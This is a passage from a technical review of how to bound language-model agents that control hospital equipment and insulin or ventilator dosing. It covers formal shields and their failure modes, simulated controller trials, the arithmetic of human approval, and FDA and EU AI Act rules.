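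The proofs also assume that the gate can evaluate each condition correctly. A dose or a temperature is a number, but some conditions need judgment, such as whether a work order really comes from the maintenance department. Ray tested language models as judges of whether an instruction was permissible. One judge, set to miss no more than about 10% of the forbidden instructions, also blocked 78% of the permitted ones. When Ray placed a small model as a gate in front of a working agent, the agent completed 18% of its tasks, down from 25%. Rules for equipment should therefore use measured quantities wherever possible.

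### Where the guarantee can fail

A shield's proof applies to the model, so its protection of the hospital depends on four assumptions.

**The shield assumes that the model includes everything the equipment can do.** Suppose that on a very hot afternoon the water warms by two levels per step while the chiller is off. The shield permits "off" at level 1, the water reaches level 3 in the first step, and it then passes the limit because the lock keeps the chiller off. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield guarantees nothing once the environment departs from the model, and the algorithm counts such cases as wins for the controller. The gateway should therefore compare each measurement with the outcomes the model allows, and switch to a fallback controller when they disagree. The engineer could also include the two-level rise in the model, but in this example the shield would then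 never let the agent switch the chiller off.

Researchers have tried to do without a complete model, but each method adds an assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns the probabilities during operation, but someone has to know in advance which outcomes are possible. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. Data alone cannot establish which events are possible, because an event that is absent from the records may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every possible event. If the true probability of a pump failure is lower than that minimum, the shield may not account for the failure.

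**The shield knows the current state.** If the sensor reads level 1 when the water is at level 2, the shield permits "off" and the agent falls into the trap. An engineer can prevent this by permitting only commands that are safe in every state consistent with the reading. If the sensor can be wrong by one level either way, the shield then allows "off" only when the reading is 0. The state also includes the lock, so the shield has to record what the chiller did rather than what the agent requested. In the software by Pranger and Könighofer, the user writes the function that translates measurements into states of the model. An error in this function, such as confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius, would make the shield check commands against the wrong state.

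For insulin dosing, the shield would also have to allow for the patient's unmeasured insulin sensitivity and digestion, and it might find no dose that is safe in every case.

**The shield's guarantee depends on every command passing through it.** A schedule program or a technician might switch off the chiller at level 2 without going through the shield. On BACnet equipment, a higher-priority write also overrides a command the shield permitted. Pranger and Könighofer's method can model other parties as opponents who choose the worst possible action, but if an opponent may switch the chiller off at any moment, the algorithm deletes all eight states. In practice, the hospital has to send the schedule program's commands through the same gateway and let the technician's manual control suspend the agent.

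**The rule is complete.** The chiller's rule forbids water that is too warm but not water that is too cold, so the shield would let the agent run the chiller at level 0 indefinitely. The same gap is more dangerous on the insulin pump, where an agent can obey the rule "glucose must never fall below 70 mg/dL" by giving no insulin, and the patient would develop ketoacidosis. The shield needs a second rule that limits how long the patient may go without insulin. If glucose is low when the patient reaches that limit, no dose satisfies both rules and a clinician has to decide.

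None of these conditions concerns the language model, so the guarantee survives a new model version or a misleading prompt.

### How quickly the model grows

The chiller model had only eight states. A more realistic model with 20 water temperatures, ten humidity levels, ten outdoor temperatures and three chillers, each with five possible combinations of running, resting and lock time, would have 20 × 10 × 10 × 5³, or 250,000 states. Adding ten rooms with ten temperature levels each would multiply that number by ten billion.

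The usual remedy is to leave out everything that does not affect the rule. The shield for the water tank left out the heater's energy use, even though the controller had to minimize it. Heck and colleagues used models with 15 to about 87,000 states. The basic risk calculation took less than a second for each model, and even their slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second. The chillers' 250,000 states are therefore not far beyond what researchers have tested, but the ten rooms need a different approach.

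An engineer could give each room its own small shield, but this works only if the rooms do not affect one another. If two rooms share a fan, their shields might each permit a higher airflow that the fan cannot supply to both, so a further limit has to divide the fan's capacity between them. Coarser steps also reduce the number of states, but they make the shield more restrictive. If one step covers 2 °C, the shield has to treat the water as if it were at the warm end of that range.

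Simulating random futures avoids listing every state, but it requires a lot of computation when the permitted risk is very small. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that such methods scale poorly at high levels of safety. Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million faultless trials, as calculated earlier, and the program would have to simulate that many for each decision.

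The work of modeling has also limited the use of shields. Pranger and Könighofer write that reinforcement-learning researchers have rarely applied them because doing so takes expertise in formal methods and considerable engineering. The only tool they knew of that computes shields for probabilistic models was their own, Tempest. They have now connected it to common learning software, but the user still has to supply the model.

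### Trials on glucose control and building energy

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested a shield for diabetes treatment in a simulator. They trained eight kinds of learning program to recommend insulin boluses and meals while respecting safety limits. They tested each kind on three combinations of diabetes type and treatment and three age groups, for 72 settings in all. Programs that met the limits on the patients used for training often broke them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

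The researchers then added a shield that predicts the patient's glucose for each of the program's preferred recommendations, using a neural network that adapts to the patient's recent history. For the stronger programs, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14%.

This shield has no formal guarantee, because it penalizes risky recommendations instead of forbidding them. It subtracts a finite amount from the logarithm of each risky choice's probability. If the amount were 5, a dose that the program would have chosen half the time would still have about a 0.7% chance of being chosen. Kwon and colleagues also switch off the prediction when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small measurement errors in this range made the shield recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and recommends sugar. Just above 60 mg/dL,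 where another dose would be most dangerous, the patient depends on the learned program alone. An agent that controls a pump would need a fixed rule for this range too, such as no bolus below 80 mg/dL.

Trials on building equipment have also used simulators. Besides the water tank, Zhou and colleagues tested their gate on batteries in a simulated group of buildings, where it had to keep the batteries' charge and the power sent to the grid within limits. Four language models each recovered in 10 to 15 of 15 runs with the gate that compares each violation separately, against 5 of 15 with the gate that demanded full recovery at once. One model stalled because it never proposed the last command needed, although the gate had accepted all its earlier ones.

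A battery is easier to model than a ward full of people because its charge follows closely from the power going in and out. Chiller switching is also easier to model, since it involves few commands, known lock times and a temperature that changes slowly. A hospital could reasonably try a formal shield there, with the chiller's own interlocks still in place.

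## Trials of language models as controllers

An agent that controls equipment well sends fewer dangerous commands, so an interlock or a dose limit has fewer chances to fail. Researchers have tested language models as controllers of offices, crops, insulin pumps and ventilators, mostly in simulation. In several of these trials, the only fixed limit on commands was a check that the device could accept them.

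### Setpoints in a working office

Neubauer and colleagues found little evidence from real buildings. Of the 66 studies they reviewed, 32 concerned energy modeling, which mostly means preparing simulations of a building rather than operating the building. Only four studies reached the pilot level. The reviewers judged each study by how realistic its test was and how much responsibility for the physical decision it gave the model. They classed three as suitable for near-term use, 63 as research only, and none as ready now.

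Two studies illustrate why good test results may not carry over to a hospital. In one, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy in diagnosing air-handler faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model needed separate training for chillers. In the other, a group of language-model agents gave different recommendations for saving energy when the researchers repeated the run.

In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) describe one of the few trials in an occupied building, a Japanese office. A generative model provided supervisory control by choosing the air conditioning's temperature setpoints. Its prompt contained indoor and outdoor temperatures, the positions of people in the room, earlier measurements, and the workers' comments on their comfort. Energy use was up to 47.92% lower than under baseline operation, and comfort was up to 26.36% better.

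These are the best results, not averages. The improvement remained after the researchers used regression to adjust for weather and occupancy. But a large saving can also mean that the baseline was wasteful. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in another real office that cut heating and cooling energy by 40% without a language model, using model predictive control, which plans ahead with a mathematical model of the building. When Luo and colleagues alternated their learning program with a modern conventional one from day to day, the savings were 9% and 13%. A similar comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller would show how much the language model contributes.

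Sawada and colleagues also found that the model's setpoints became more stable when they prompted it to give reasons based on the data. This helps performance, but it also means rewording the prompt can change how the building runs. A fixed range of setpoints would apply under either prompt.

### Less electricity but less fresh air

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, tested direct control in a simulated building where one air handler served four zones. Every five minutes, GPT-5 received the temperatures, carbon dioxide levels and outdoor conditions as text and set seven actuators: four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the supply fan. A parser checked the format of each command and the range of each value.

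Over five summer days, repeated three times, GPT-5 ran a simulated building on 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity than a controller based on Guideline 36. But it brought in less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within limits less often. Hot, humid outdoor air takes energy to cool and dry, so part of the saving may have come from poorer ventilation. A reinforcement-learning program trained on the same simulated building saved 4.5% while keeping both temperature and carbon dioxide under better control.

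The parser could not prevent the poorer ventilation, because a damper position can be within its range and still give a room too little air. A minimum outdoor airflow, like the one in the hospital's envelope, would have kept the agent from saving energy by under-ventilating rooms. The researchers could then have compared electricity use at equal air quality.

Shioda and colleagues also tried to train a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, that a building's owner could run on site. They simulated the rest of the day after each command it proposed and rewarded those that led to better results. After 200 training steps, the model controlled the building no better than before. It could not reliably predict how temperature and carbon dioxide would respond to a command. GPT-5 did better, correctly identifying three of the four effects they tested.

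One of the study's findings also applies to learned monitors. A neural network estimated how well the day would go after a given command. Across 470 commands, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated results, yet it identified the best command in only 7 of 30 situations. Such a network can achieve a near-perfect correlation by distinguishing hot afternoons, which use more energy, from cool mornings, even if it can't rank the commands available on a given afternoon. Engineers should therefore test a learned monitor on different commands in the same situation before using it.

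### Greenhouses and a season of wheat

Du and Chan cite a greenhouse trial with live plants, in which three versions of a controller based on GPT-4o, an older model, tried to hold the climate at set targets. One version worked from its prompt alone, another could query a database, and the third had both the database and predictions. Du and Chan class this as direct control with no guarantees. They consider it suitable only in rare cases, for slow processes that tolerate a late reply, and see such trials mainly as a way to test a model's ability.

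*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) describes a longer test, in which an agent managed a simulated wheat field for a 241-day season. Each day, GPT-5.6 Luna answered four prompts, one each to summarize the measurements, choose an action, revise its amount and review the outcome. A fixed program then checked that the action was on a list of 17 actions. The largest amounts on the list were 8 kg of a nutrient per hectare and 2 cm of water.

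The comparison was a reinforcement-learning program that had trained on one location and one year's weather. The researchers tested both controllers there, and then with different soil, location and weather:

| | Agent | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Yield in the training conditions | 4,152 kg/ha | 5,976 kg/ha |
| Yield in the new conditions | 6,519 kg/ha | 110 kg/ha |
| Nitrogen used in the new conditions | 98 kg/ha | 632 kg/ha |
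| Water used in the new conditions | 28.5 cm | 113 cm |

The agent seems to have benefited from general knowledge when the conditions changed. But the trained program was easy to beat in the second test because it had learned from only one set of conditions.

The trained program also shows how small applications add up. It chose from the same list as the agent, so every amount it applied was permitted, yet it used 632 kg of nitrogen per hectare on a crop that yielded almost nothing. A cap on the season's total would have stopped it much earlier.

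### Insulin decisions once an hour

The most detailed clinical test, by Li and colleagues, has 212 tasks, each covering three days for a simulated patient. The tasks come from 32 scenarios, such as a canceled meal after a bolus, a leaking infusion site, or a sensor that reads too high. In the main test, the agent saw glucose readings, the pump's status, its own records and estimates of the insulin on board, but was not told about meals, exercise or illness. It made decisions hourly and could make up to six extra ones a day.

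The main comparison was OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin delivery from glucose readings, here every 15 minutes. The researchers scored each controller as

score = 0.50 · T + 0.35 · L + 0.15 · V.

T is the percentage of time with glucose between about 72 and 144 mg/dL. L is 100 if glucose never goes below 70 mg/dL and falls to zero if it is below 70 for 15% of the time or more. V is higher when glucose is steadier.

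| Controller | Overall score | Time in range (T) | Low-glucose score (L) | Approximate time below 70 mg/dL in three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6% | 97.3 | 18 minutes |
| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6% | 96.5 | 23 minutes |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1% | 97.9 | 13 minutes |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0% | 97.3 | 18 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6% | 96.7 | 22 minutes |
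| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0% | 96.8 | 21 minutes |

The last column is converted from the low-glucose score, assuming that no patient was low more than 15% of the time. All five language models kept patients out of low glucose slightly better than OpenAPS. Four still scored lower overall, mainly because their patients spent less time in range.

The comparison between Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAPS depends on how often each makes decisions. When Li and colleagues ran OpenAPS once an hour, it scored 63.2, about 10 points below the agent. But OpenAPS needs no expensive model calls and can run at every five-minute sensor reading. Its score rose from 68.4 to 71.2 when the interval shortened from 30 to 15 minutes, and another gain of that size would bring it level with the agent. The agent's prompt also stated the objective behind the score, an objective OpenAPS was not designed for. The agent's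 2.3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it controls glucose better than a conventional program at its best.

The low-glucose score also counts a minute at 69 mg/dL the same as a minute at 40, although a level of 40 could be fatal. One scenario involved a nine-year-old girl who missed breakfast after an insulin bolus and then exercised, while her sensor read too high. On the first morning the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, requested a finger-prick test, which showed 50, and gave her sugar. It found the same error the next morning. On the third morning it reduced the background insulin in advance because its notes recorded the earlier lows.

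Under the agent, the girl's glucose was still below 70 mg/dL for about two and a half hours over three days, compared with nearly eight hours under OpenAPS. The agent did better because it checked the sensor against a second measurement. Nothing required this check, but a fixed rule could make it mandatory before any bolus once the sensor has proved wrong.

### Reports, notes and a background controller

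The pump's own interface limited the agents' commands in these tests, but none of its limits depended on current glucose or insulin on board. The interface recorded each refused command and the reason, but Li and colleagues give no total and mention only one refusal, the early bolus during the leak described at the start. A count for each model would show how often the interface blocked that model's commands.

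The researchers also tested the agent with a conventional controller running underneath it. This controller adjusted the basal rate every five minutes, while the agent kept its slower schedule and chose boluses and sugar. The tests covered three patients, with one run for each arrangement:

| Case | Agent alone | Agent with background controller | Background controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping slow meals | 80.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
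| End of a stressful period | 80.2 | 82.8 | 79.1 |
| Eating again after illness | 74.7 | 74.5 | 67.7 |

The combination scored best in two cases and about the same as the agent alone in the third. This supports the usual division between a slow supervisor and a fast controller, though there were only three runs. The tests provide no evidence about protection against low glucose, because no patient's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL under any arrangement.

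The background controller also did not limit what the agent could do. If the agent set a temporary basal rate, that rate overrode the controller until it expired or the agent canceled it. An agent that wrongly set a high rate would therefore have disabled the controller that might have corrected the mistake. For safety, the controller should take priority at least when glucose is heading too low, so that it can reduce insulin whatever rate the agent has set.

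Giving the agent more information raised its scores much more than having it decide more often. In a case with a leaking infusion site, the agent scored 55.2 with device data alone and 98.4 when it also received meal times and written reports about events. Meal times without the written reports raised the score only to 60.1. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours, still without reports, added 10.5 points. In a case with mixed exercise, full information added 15.7 points and more frequent decisions added 3.7. Each result comes from a single run with one patient.

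An agent that benefits this much from written reports could also do badly when a report is wrong. If a patient writes that dinner is about to start and then skips it, the agent may give insulin for a meal the patient never eats. The dose limit should therefore depend on measured glucose and recorded insulin, which a mistaken message does not change.

The agent also improved with experience. In six week-long tests, its average score was 71.1 when it lost its notes every night, 74.4 when it kept them, and 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and planned the next. The underlying model did not change. An agent that a hospital tests with empty notes will therefore be a somewhat different controller when it is dosing patients a week later.

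### A fixed safety layer that left failures

Sarkar first trained a reinforcement-learning program to dose insulin in a simulator, then trained two small language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate its doses and explain them in plain language. The tests used ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents, with 100 randomized days each. The patients ate 180 grams of carbohydrate a day without announcing their meals to the controller.

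A fixed safety layer checked every dose against two rules. If a dose would raise the insulin on board above a limit for that patient, the layer reduced the dose enough to stay within the limit. If glucose was near the low range and falling fast (for example, below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute), the layer allowed only basal insulin. A separate detector looked for contradictions, such as a large dose with an explanation that glucose was falling rapidly. When it found one, the pump returned to a preset low rate and sent a call for help.

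The table counts a failure when glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

| Controller | Knows about meals | Time in range, adults | Failures, adults | Failures, adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional dosing | Yes | 69.8% | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| Teacher | No | 69.1% | 2.79% | 4.93% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 71.3% | 1.70% | 1.60% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | No | 73.5% | 1.60% | 1.48% |

The better language model kept adults' glucose in range for longer than conventional dosing did, but it failed more than four times as often. Part of the difference arises because the conventional method received notice of each meal 20 minutes ahead, with realistic errors in the carbohydrate count, while the other controllers had to react after glucose rose. If the failure figures are shares of days, 1.60% is nearly six days a year, which is far too many for a real pump.

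The safety layer's rules can still fail in several ways. For example, the earlier patient's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. If the limit on insulin on board is 4 units, a dose of 3 units passes both rules when glucose is 130 mg/dL, with no insulin on board and no meal coming. That dose would eventually lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, which is more than the starting 130 mg/dL. The second rule applies only after glucose drops below 100 mg/dL, when the insulin is already in the body. The barrier condition described earlier would have allowed 1.2 units, because it takes current glucose into account.

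A slower fall of 1.5 mg/dL a minute also doesn't trigger the second rule, though it takes glucose from 100 to 40 mg/dL in 40 minutes. Because both rules only reduce insulin, neither can prevent a failure caused by too little insulin. The detector can fail if the sensor reads too high. The model may then request a large dose and explain that glucose is high, and the detector finds no contradiction.

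The first rule also reduces an absurdly large dose to the maximum allowed, whereas a hard limit on an infusion pump would block it. If the model requests 30 units by mistake, the patient may still receive 4 units.

The source of the figures is also unclear. In a note under the results, Sarkar describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper by other researchers, but does not specify which rows come from new simulations. Ten patients with 100 days each make 1,000 days, so a share of failed days should be a multiple of 0.1%, but several of the rates, including 0.35% and 2.79%, are not. They may be averages over repeated runs or figures from the earlier paper.

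Even if the figures are accurate, it is unclear why the language models failed less often than their teacher. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smoothed out the teacher's extreme decisions. The safety layer could also be the reason, since Sarkar describes the teacher as running on its own. Testing the teacher with the same layer would separate the two explanations. Sarkar lists the layer's intervention rate among the quantities studied but reports no value.

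### A language model as auditor

*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to choose ventilator settings for simulated patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The settings are always a compromise, because larger breaths remove more carbon dioxide but can damage stiff lungs. Every 30 minutes for 24 simulated hours, several prompted copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, assessed the patient, proposed settings and chose among them. An auditor, also a language model, checked each stage for factual errors, contradictions and missing safety limits, and could require a new answer or write a corrected one.

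The auditor intervened more often for sicker patients, correcting 2.5% of planning outputs in mild cases and 11.5% in severe ones. Most of the errors it found in severe cases were contradictions, such as a plan to increase the volume of each breath after a diagnosis of stiff lungs. The reported "safety recovery rate" for these corrections was 94.2%. If this is the share of corrections that restored safety, about 0.7% of planning decisions in severe cases remained unsafe, or roughly one every three days for each patient. This estimate excludes any errors the auditor missed.

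The full system was much safer than a single model with a few examples in its prompt. In severe cases, the rate of dangerously acidic blood fell from 36.57% to 7.98%, and the rate of excessive breath volumes fell from 18.85% to 1.19%. The auditor accounts for only part of the improvement, because the system also divided the work among specialized prompts. Without the auditor, the oxygen score for severe patients fell by about 3%. Hao and colleagues do not report how many more limits the system broke without it. Their tables also do not include the standard clinical protocol as a separate controller, so they do not show whether the system is safer than ordinary care.

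The remaining violations need different bounds. Blood acidity depends on the patient's illness, so no check on the settings can guarantee that it stays within limits. The agent chooses the breath volume directly, so a fixed program could refuse nearly every excessive value.

In one example from the paper, the system set a limit of 7 mL per kilogram for a patient with an ideal weight of 45.5 kg, which allows 318.5 mL per breath. The ventilator was set to 320 mL, and the auditor approved a final plan that kept it there. The excess is far too small to harm anyone, but one line of ordinary code would have caught it.

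A language-model auditor is more useful for judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a plan fits a diagnosis. It works best in addition to fixed limits. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes, much as an interlock fails when it reads the same faulty sensor as the controller. Hao and colleagues describe their system as support for a clinician and write that clinical use requires hardware limits, such as pressure valves, that override the software.

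### What a simulator can show

A simulator can run the same patient through the same three days under two controllers, which no clinical trial can do. It also lets researchers compare the true glucose level with the sensor's false reading, and create leaks and sensor faults without hurting anyone. Failures in a simulator are therefore useful evidence. If an agent keeps adding insulin during a simulated leak, for example, engineers have good reason to limit repeated boluses before anyone tries the agent on a patient.

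Success in a simulator is weaker evidence, because the simulator contains only the events and faults that its developers included. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their simulator and real physiology limit how far their results apply to patients. Sarkar notes that in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator used in that study as a substitute for animal trials. That approval does not cover trials in people. Real patients also forget to charge the pump, misread messages and eat meals they don't report.

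Average scores also don't measure how often rare disasters would happen. The 212 tasks cover 636 patient-days. Even if none of those days had included a life-threatening low, the true rate could still be about 0.5% of days (3/636), or nearly two days a year. The tasks deliberately overrepresent difficult situations, so the results do not estimate how often an agent would fail in everyday use.

More simulations help, but the number needed can be very large. The lung simulator that Hao and colleagues used takes about 156 seconds per step. As calculated earlier, an engineer needs about three million faultless decisions to show an error rate below one in a million. At one step per decision, that would take a single computer about 15 years. They also built a learned approximation that takes about two seconds per step, but its errors would affect the test results. A fixed dose limit is far easier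 to check, because a pump that delivers up to 10 units in steps of 0.05 has only 200 possible boluses and an engineer can try them all.

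## Deciding which commands the agent may issue alone

Bounds limit the harm an agent can do, but the hospital still has to decide which commands within those bounds the agent may send without asking anyone. For example, it might let the agent set chilled-water temperatures by itself but only recommend drug doses.

### Four levels of responsibility

Neubauer and colleagues distinguish four ways to divide a decision between a language model and a person. The hospital examples in the table are illustrative.

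| Level | What the model does | What a person does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Decides and carries it out | The agent suggests colder chilled water, and a technician enters the setpoint |
| Reviewed | Produces code, a report or a set of parameters | Reviews the result before using it | The agent drafts next week's ventilation schedule |
| Autonomous, low risk | Sends commands in a bounded, low-stakes setting | Gives no prior approval | The agent adjusts the temperature setpoint of an office |
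| Autonomous, high risk | Sends commands that affect the safety of equipment or people | Gives no prior approval | The agent chooses which chillers run |

None of the 66 studies in the review gave a model authority to take high-risk actions on its own. Four let a model take low-risk actions on its own, all in comfort or advisory settings. The reviewers write that any role beyond advising requires enforced limits, fixed fallback controllers and independent sensor checks, which they found missing from current prototypes.

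A command's risk depends on the bounds, so the levels alone do not determine which commands are low risk. The reviewers class equipment sequencing as high risk, and a wrong sequence could leave a hospital without cooling. But a working shield limits the agent to sequences that keep the water cold enough. An engineer should therefore base the risk rating on the worst command the bounds allow, not the worst one the agent could send.

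### Arguments for narrow and wide authority

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, nine government agencies from seven countries favor narrow authority for AI. Operational technology means programmable systems that interact with the physical world, including building management systems. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure.

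The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. By safety, the agencies mean protection from physical harm. This rules out an agent that decides whether a boiler may keep firing past its limit, but not clearly one that chooses between two safe water temperatures.

More broadly, they tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and slow replies, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. But they do not ask for human approval of every command. Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change of state as a trigger for involving a person.

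The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access back into it. An agent that writes setpoints needs a path back in, so a hospital that uses one departs from this design. The hospital can limit the exposure by making the gateway the only such path.

The argument for giving the agent wider authority is that fixed rules miss context. If a patient cancels dinner after a meal bolus, the pump's algorithm can respond only once glucose starts to fall, while an agent that reads the patient's message can act earlier. Similarly, a ventilation schedule keeps running when staff change how they use a room. In the simulated insulin trials, giving the agent meal times and written reports improved its results considerably.

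Withholding authority from the agent can also cause harm. People get tired and make mistakes, as the infusion errors in English hospitals illustrate, and a command that needs the patient's approval at three in the morning will not be carried out if the patient is asleep.

These are good reasons to give the agent information, but weaker reasons to let it set doses. The agent can often pass on that information by changing a setting on a controller that engineers have already tested. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump has such a setting for people to use, called Activity. According to Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, it reduces insulin delivery and temporarily sets a glucose target of 150 mg/dL, for example during exercise.

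Suppose an agent could turn on a similar feature after reading that the patient is going for a run. If the message is wrong, the earlier patient, with a usual target of 110 mg/dL and an ISF of 50, gets a correction dose that is 0.8 units too small, and glucose stays somewhat high for a while. If the agent instead gives a full meal bolus because of a wrong message about dinner, the patient could have a severe low. A message alone can therefore justify a short reduction in insulin, but not an extra dose.

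The comparison with tired staff is also incomplete because nobody has measured how often an agent errs on a real ward. The agent's errors would also be distributed differently, because two nurses rarely make the same mistake on the same day, while a fault in a new model version could affect every pump that uses that version.

### When human approval works

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Requiring a person to approve commands seems to combine the agent's knowledge with the person's judgment, but a search found no experiment that measured how well people review an agent's commands when requests are frequent or urgent. Any assessment of how well approval works in those conditions has to rest on arithmetic and experience with similar tasks.

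The workload alone can make approving every request impractical. If an agent that adjusts ten pumps made 240 requests a day, a nurse who spent two minutes carefully reviewing each one would need eight hours.

If a share p of n requests is wrong and the reviewer catches a share c of those, the number of wrong commands that take effect is

n × p × (1 − c).

If 1% of 240 daily requests are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses about one every four days. A reviewer who approves from habit and catches only 20% misses nearly two a day. Approving from habit is a realistic concern, because hospital staff often override soft-limit alerts.

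Careful reviewers also refuse some correct requests. If the reviewer who catches 90% of the errors also refuses 2% of the correct requests, about 70% of refusals are mistaken, because correct requests are much more common than incorrect ones. Each mistaken refusal delays treatment, and a nurse who notices the delays may start to refuse fewer requests.

Approval also takes time, during which the previous command stays in force. The engineer therefore needs to estimate how soon a wrong command would cause harm and how soon a missing one would. A chilled-water change can usually wait an hour. A patient whose blood pressure is falling may need more noradrenaline within minutes, so approval from a nurse who is ten minutes away would come too late.

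The reviewer needs information that does not come from the agent. Neubauer and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of a control decision can be coherent and persuasive but wrong, and that only someone with expertise is likely to notice. An approval screen for a drug dose should therefore show the measurements, the signed order and the last approved dose, all from the gateway's own records, before any explanation from the agent. For rare and dangerous commands, the gateway could prompt the clinician to enter the dose they expect before it shows the agent's.

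A clinician can also approve a range of doses for each pump in advance. For ten pumps, approving the ranges at the start of an eight-hour shift takes ten reviews, compared with 80 if each pump is reviewed hourly. The agent then needs further approval only for doses outside the range. Because it acts alone within the range, every dose in it has to be acceptable throughout the shift, even if the patient's condition changes.

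CISA and the other agencies share FDA's concern that people who supervise automation may lose the skill to take over. They recommend teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

### A procedure for each command

An engineer, with a clinician where patients are involved, can take each row of the command inventory through six steps:

1. Decide whether the task needs language or context. If a fixed program can do it from measurements, use the program.
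2. Identify the bounds on the command, and count only those that the agent cannot change or bypass.
3. Check the measurements that these bounds use. If a faulty reading could go unnoticed, assume that it will, and treat the bound as weak.
4. Find the worst command that could still take effect, at the worst moment. If the harm would be moderate at most, let the agent act alone.
5. If the harm could be serious or critical, let the agent act alone only if an automatic safeguard, or a person who is reliably present, can detect and reverse the command in time.
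6. Otherwise, require approval if a person can review each request properly before the delay causes harm. If not, leave the decision to a clinician, a technician or a proven automatic controller, and let the agent only advise.

The first step will remove many commands from the list. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that conventional methods are the better default for load forecasting and closed-loop control, while language models help most with interpreting manuals, alarms, work orders and people's requests. Of the studies of language-model control they discuss, the one closest to real operating conditions used a simulation calibrated to a real plant and reported a gain of only 1.9% over an expert baseline. A model can also explain a conventional controller's choices and suggest slow adjustments to its tuning, which one study found cost about one to three US cents per call.

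Some commands need to go through the procedure twice, once for raising a setting and once for lowering it, because the risks differ. Raising an operating room's airflow wastes energy, while lowering it during surgery can endanger a patient.

### US rules for insulin-dosing software

Software in the United States already doses insulin without a person approving each dose. In July 2019, Tandem Diabetes Care asked FDA to classify its dosing software, Control-IQ. New types of device start in class III, which requires premarket approval. FDA moved this type to class II in December 2019 and attached special controls, according to its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Other manufacturers can now seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in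 this category on December 3, 2025.

The special controls resemble the bounds and checks in earlier sections. A manufacturer has to provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and situations of use;
- a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely;
- evidence that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it returns;
- records of each command, its confirmation, and any alarms and malfunctions;
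- an analysis showing that a tested measure controls every hazard.

The software may take readings only from glucose sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that FDA has cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative. One such product, the Omnipod 5, delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin after 20 minutes without sensor readings. When FDA first authorized this type of software, it warned that wrong calculations, wrong commands and delays could still occur, according to MobiHealthNews.

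FDA also distinguishes between degrees of authority in insulin software. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* reproduces a regulation for software that recommends changes to insulin treatment, and FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry for software that can only suspend and resume insulin. A developer could expand an agent's authority in similar steps, starting with recommendations.

The definition of an automatic controller covers devices that calculate doses from glucose and command a pump, and it does not specify a type of algorithm. FDA might still not consider a language model substantially equivalent to existing software. The manufacturer would need clinical data, which simulated patients cannot supply, and might need new data whenever the model changed. FDA's precedent therefore supports automatic dosing by software with one narrow, tested function much more than it supports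 dosing by a general agent that also reads messages and uses other tools.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include risk management, record keeping, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

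| AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a public heating supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device, or safety component of one, that requires third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in service on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

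An agent that doses insulin would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The rules for such devices may change again. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make medical-device law the main framework for these devices.

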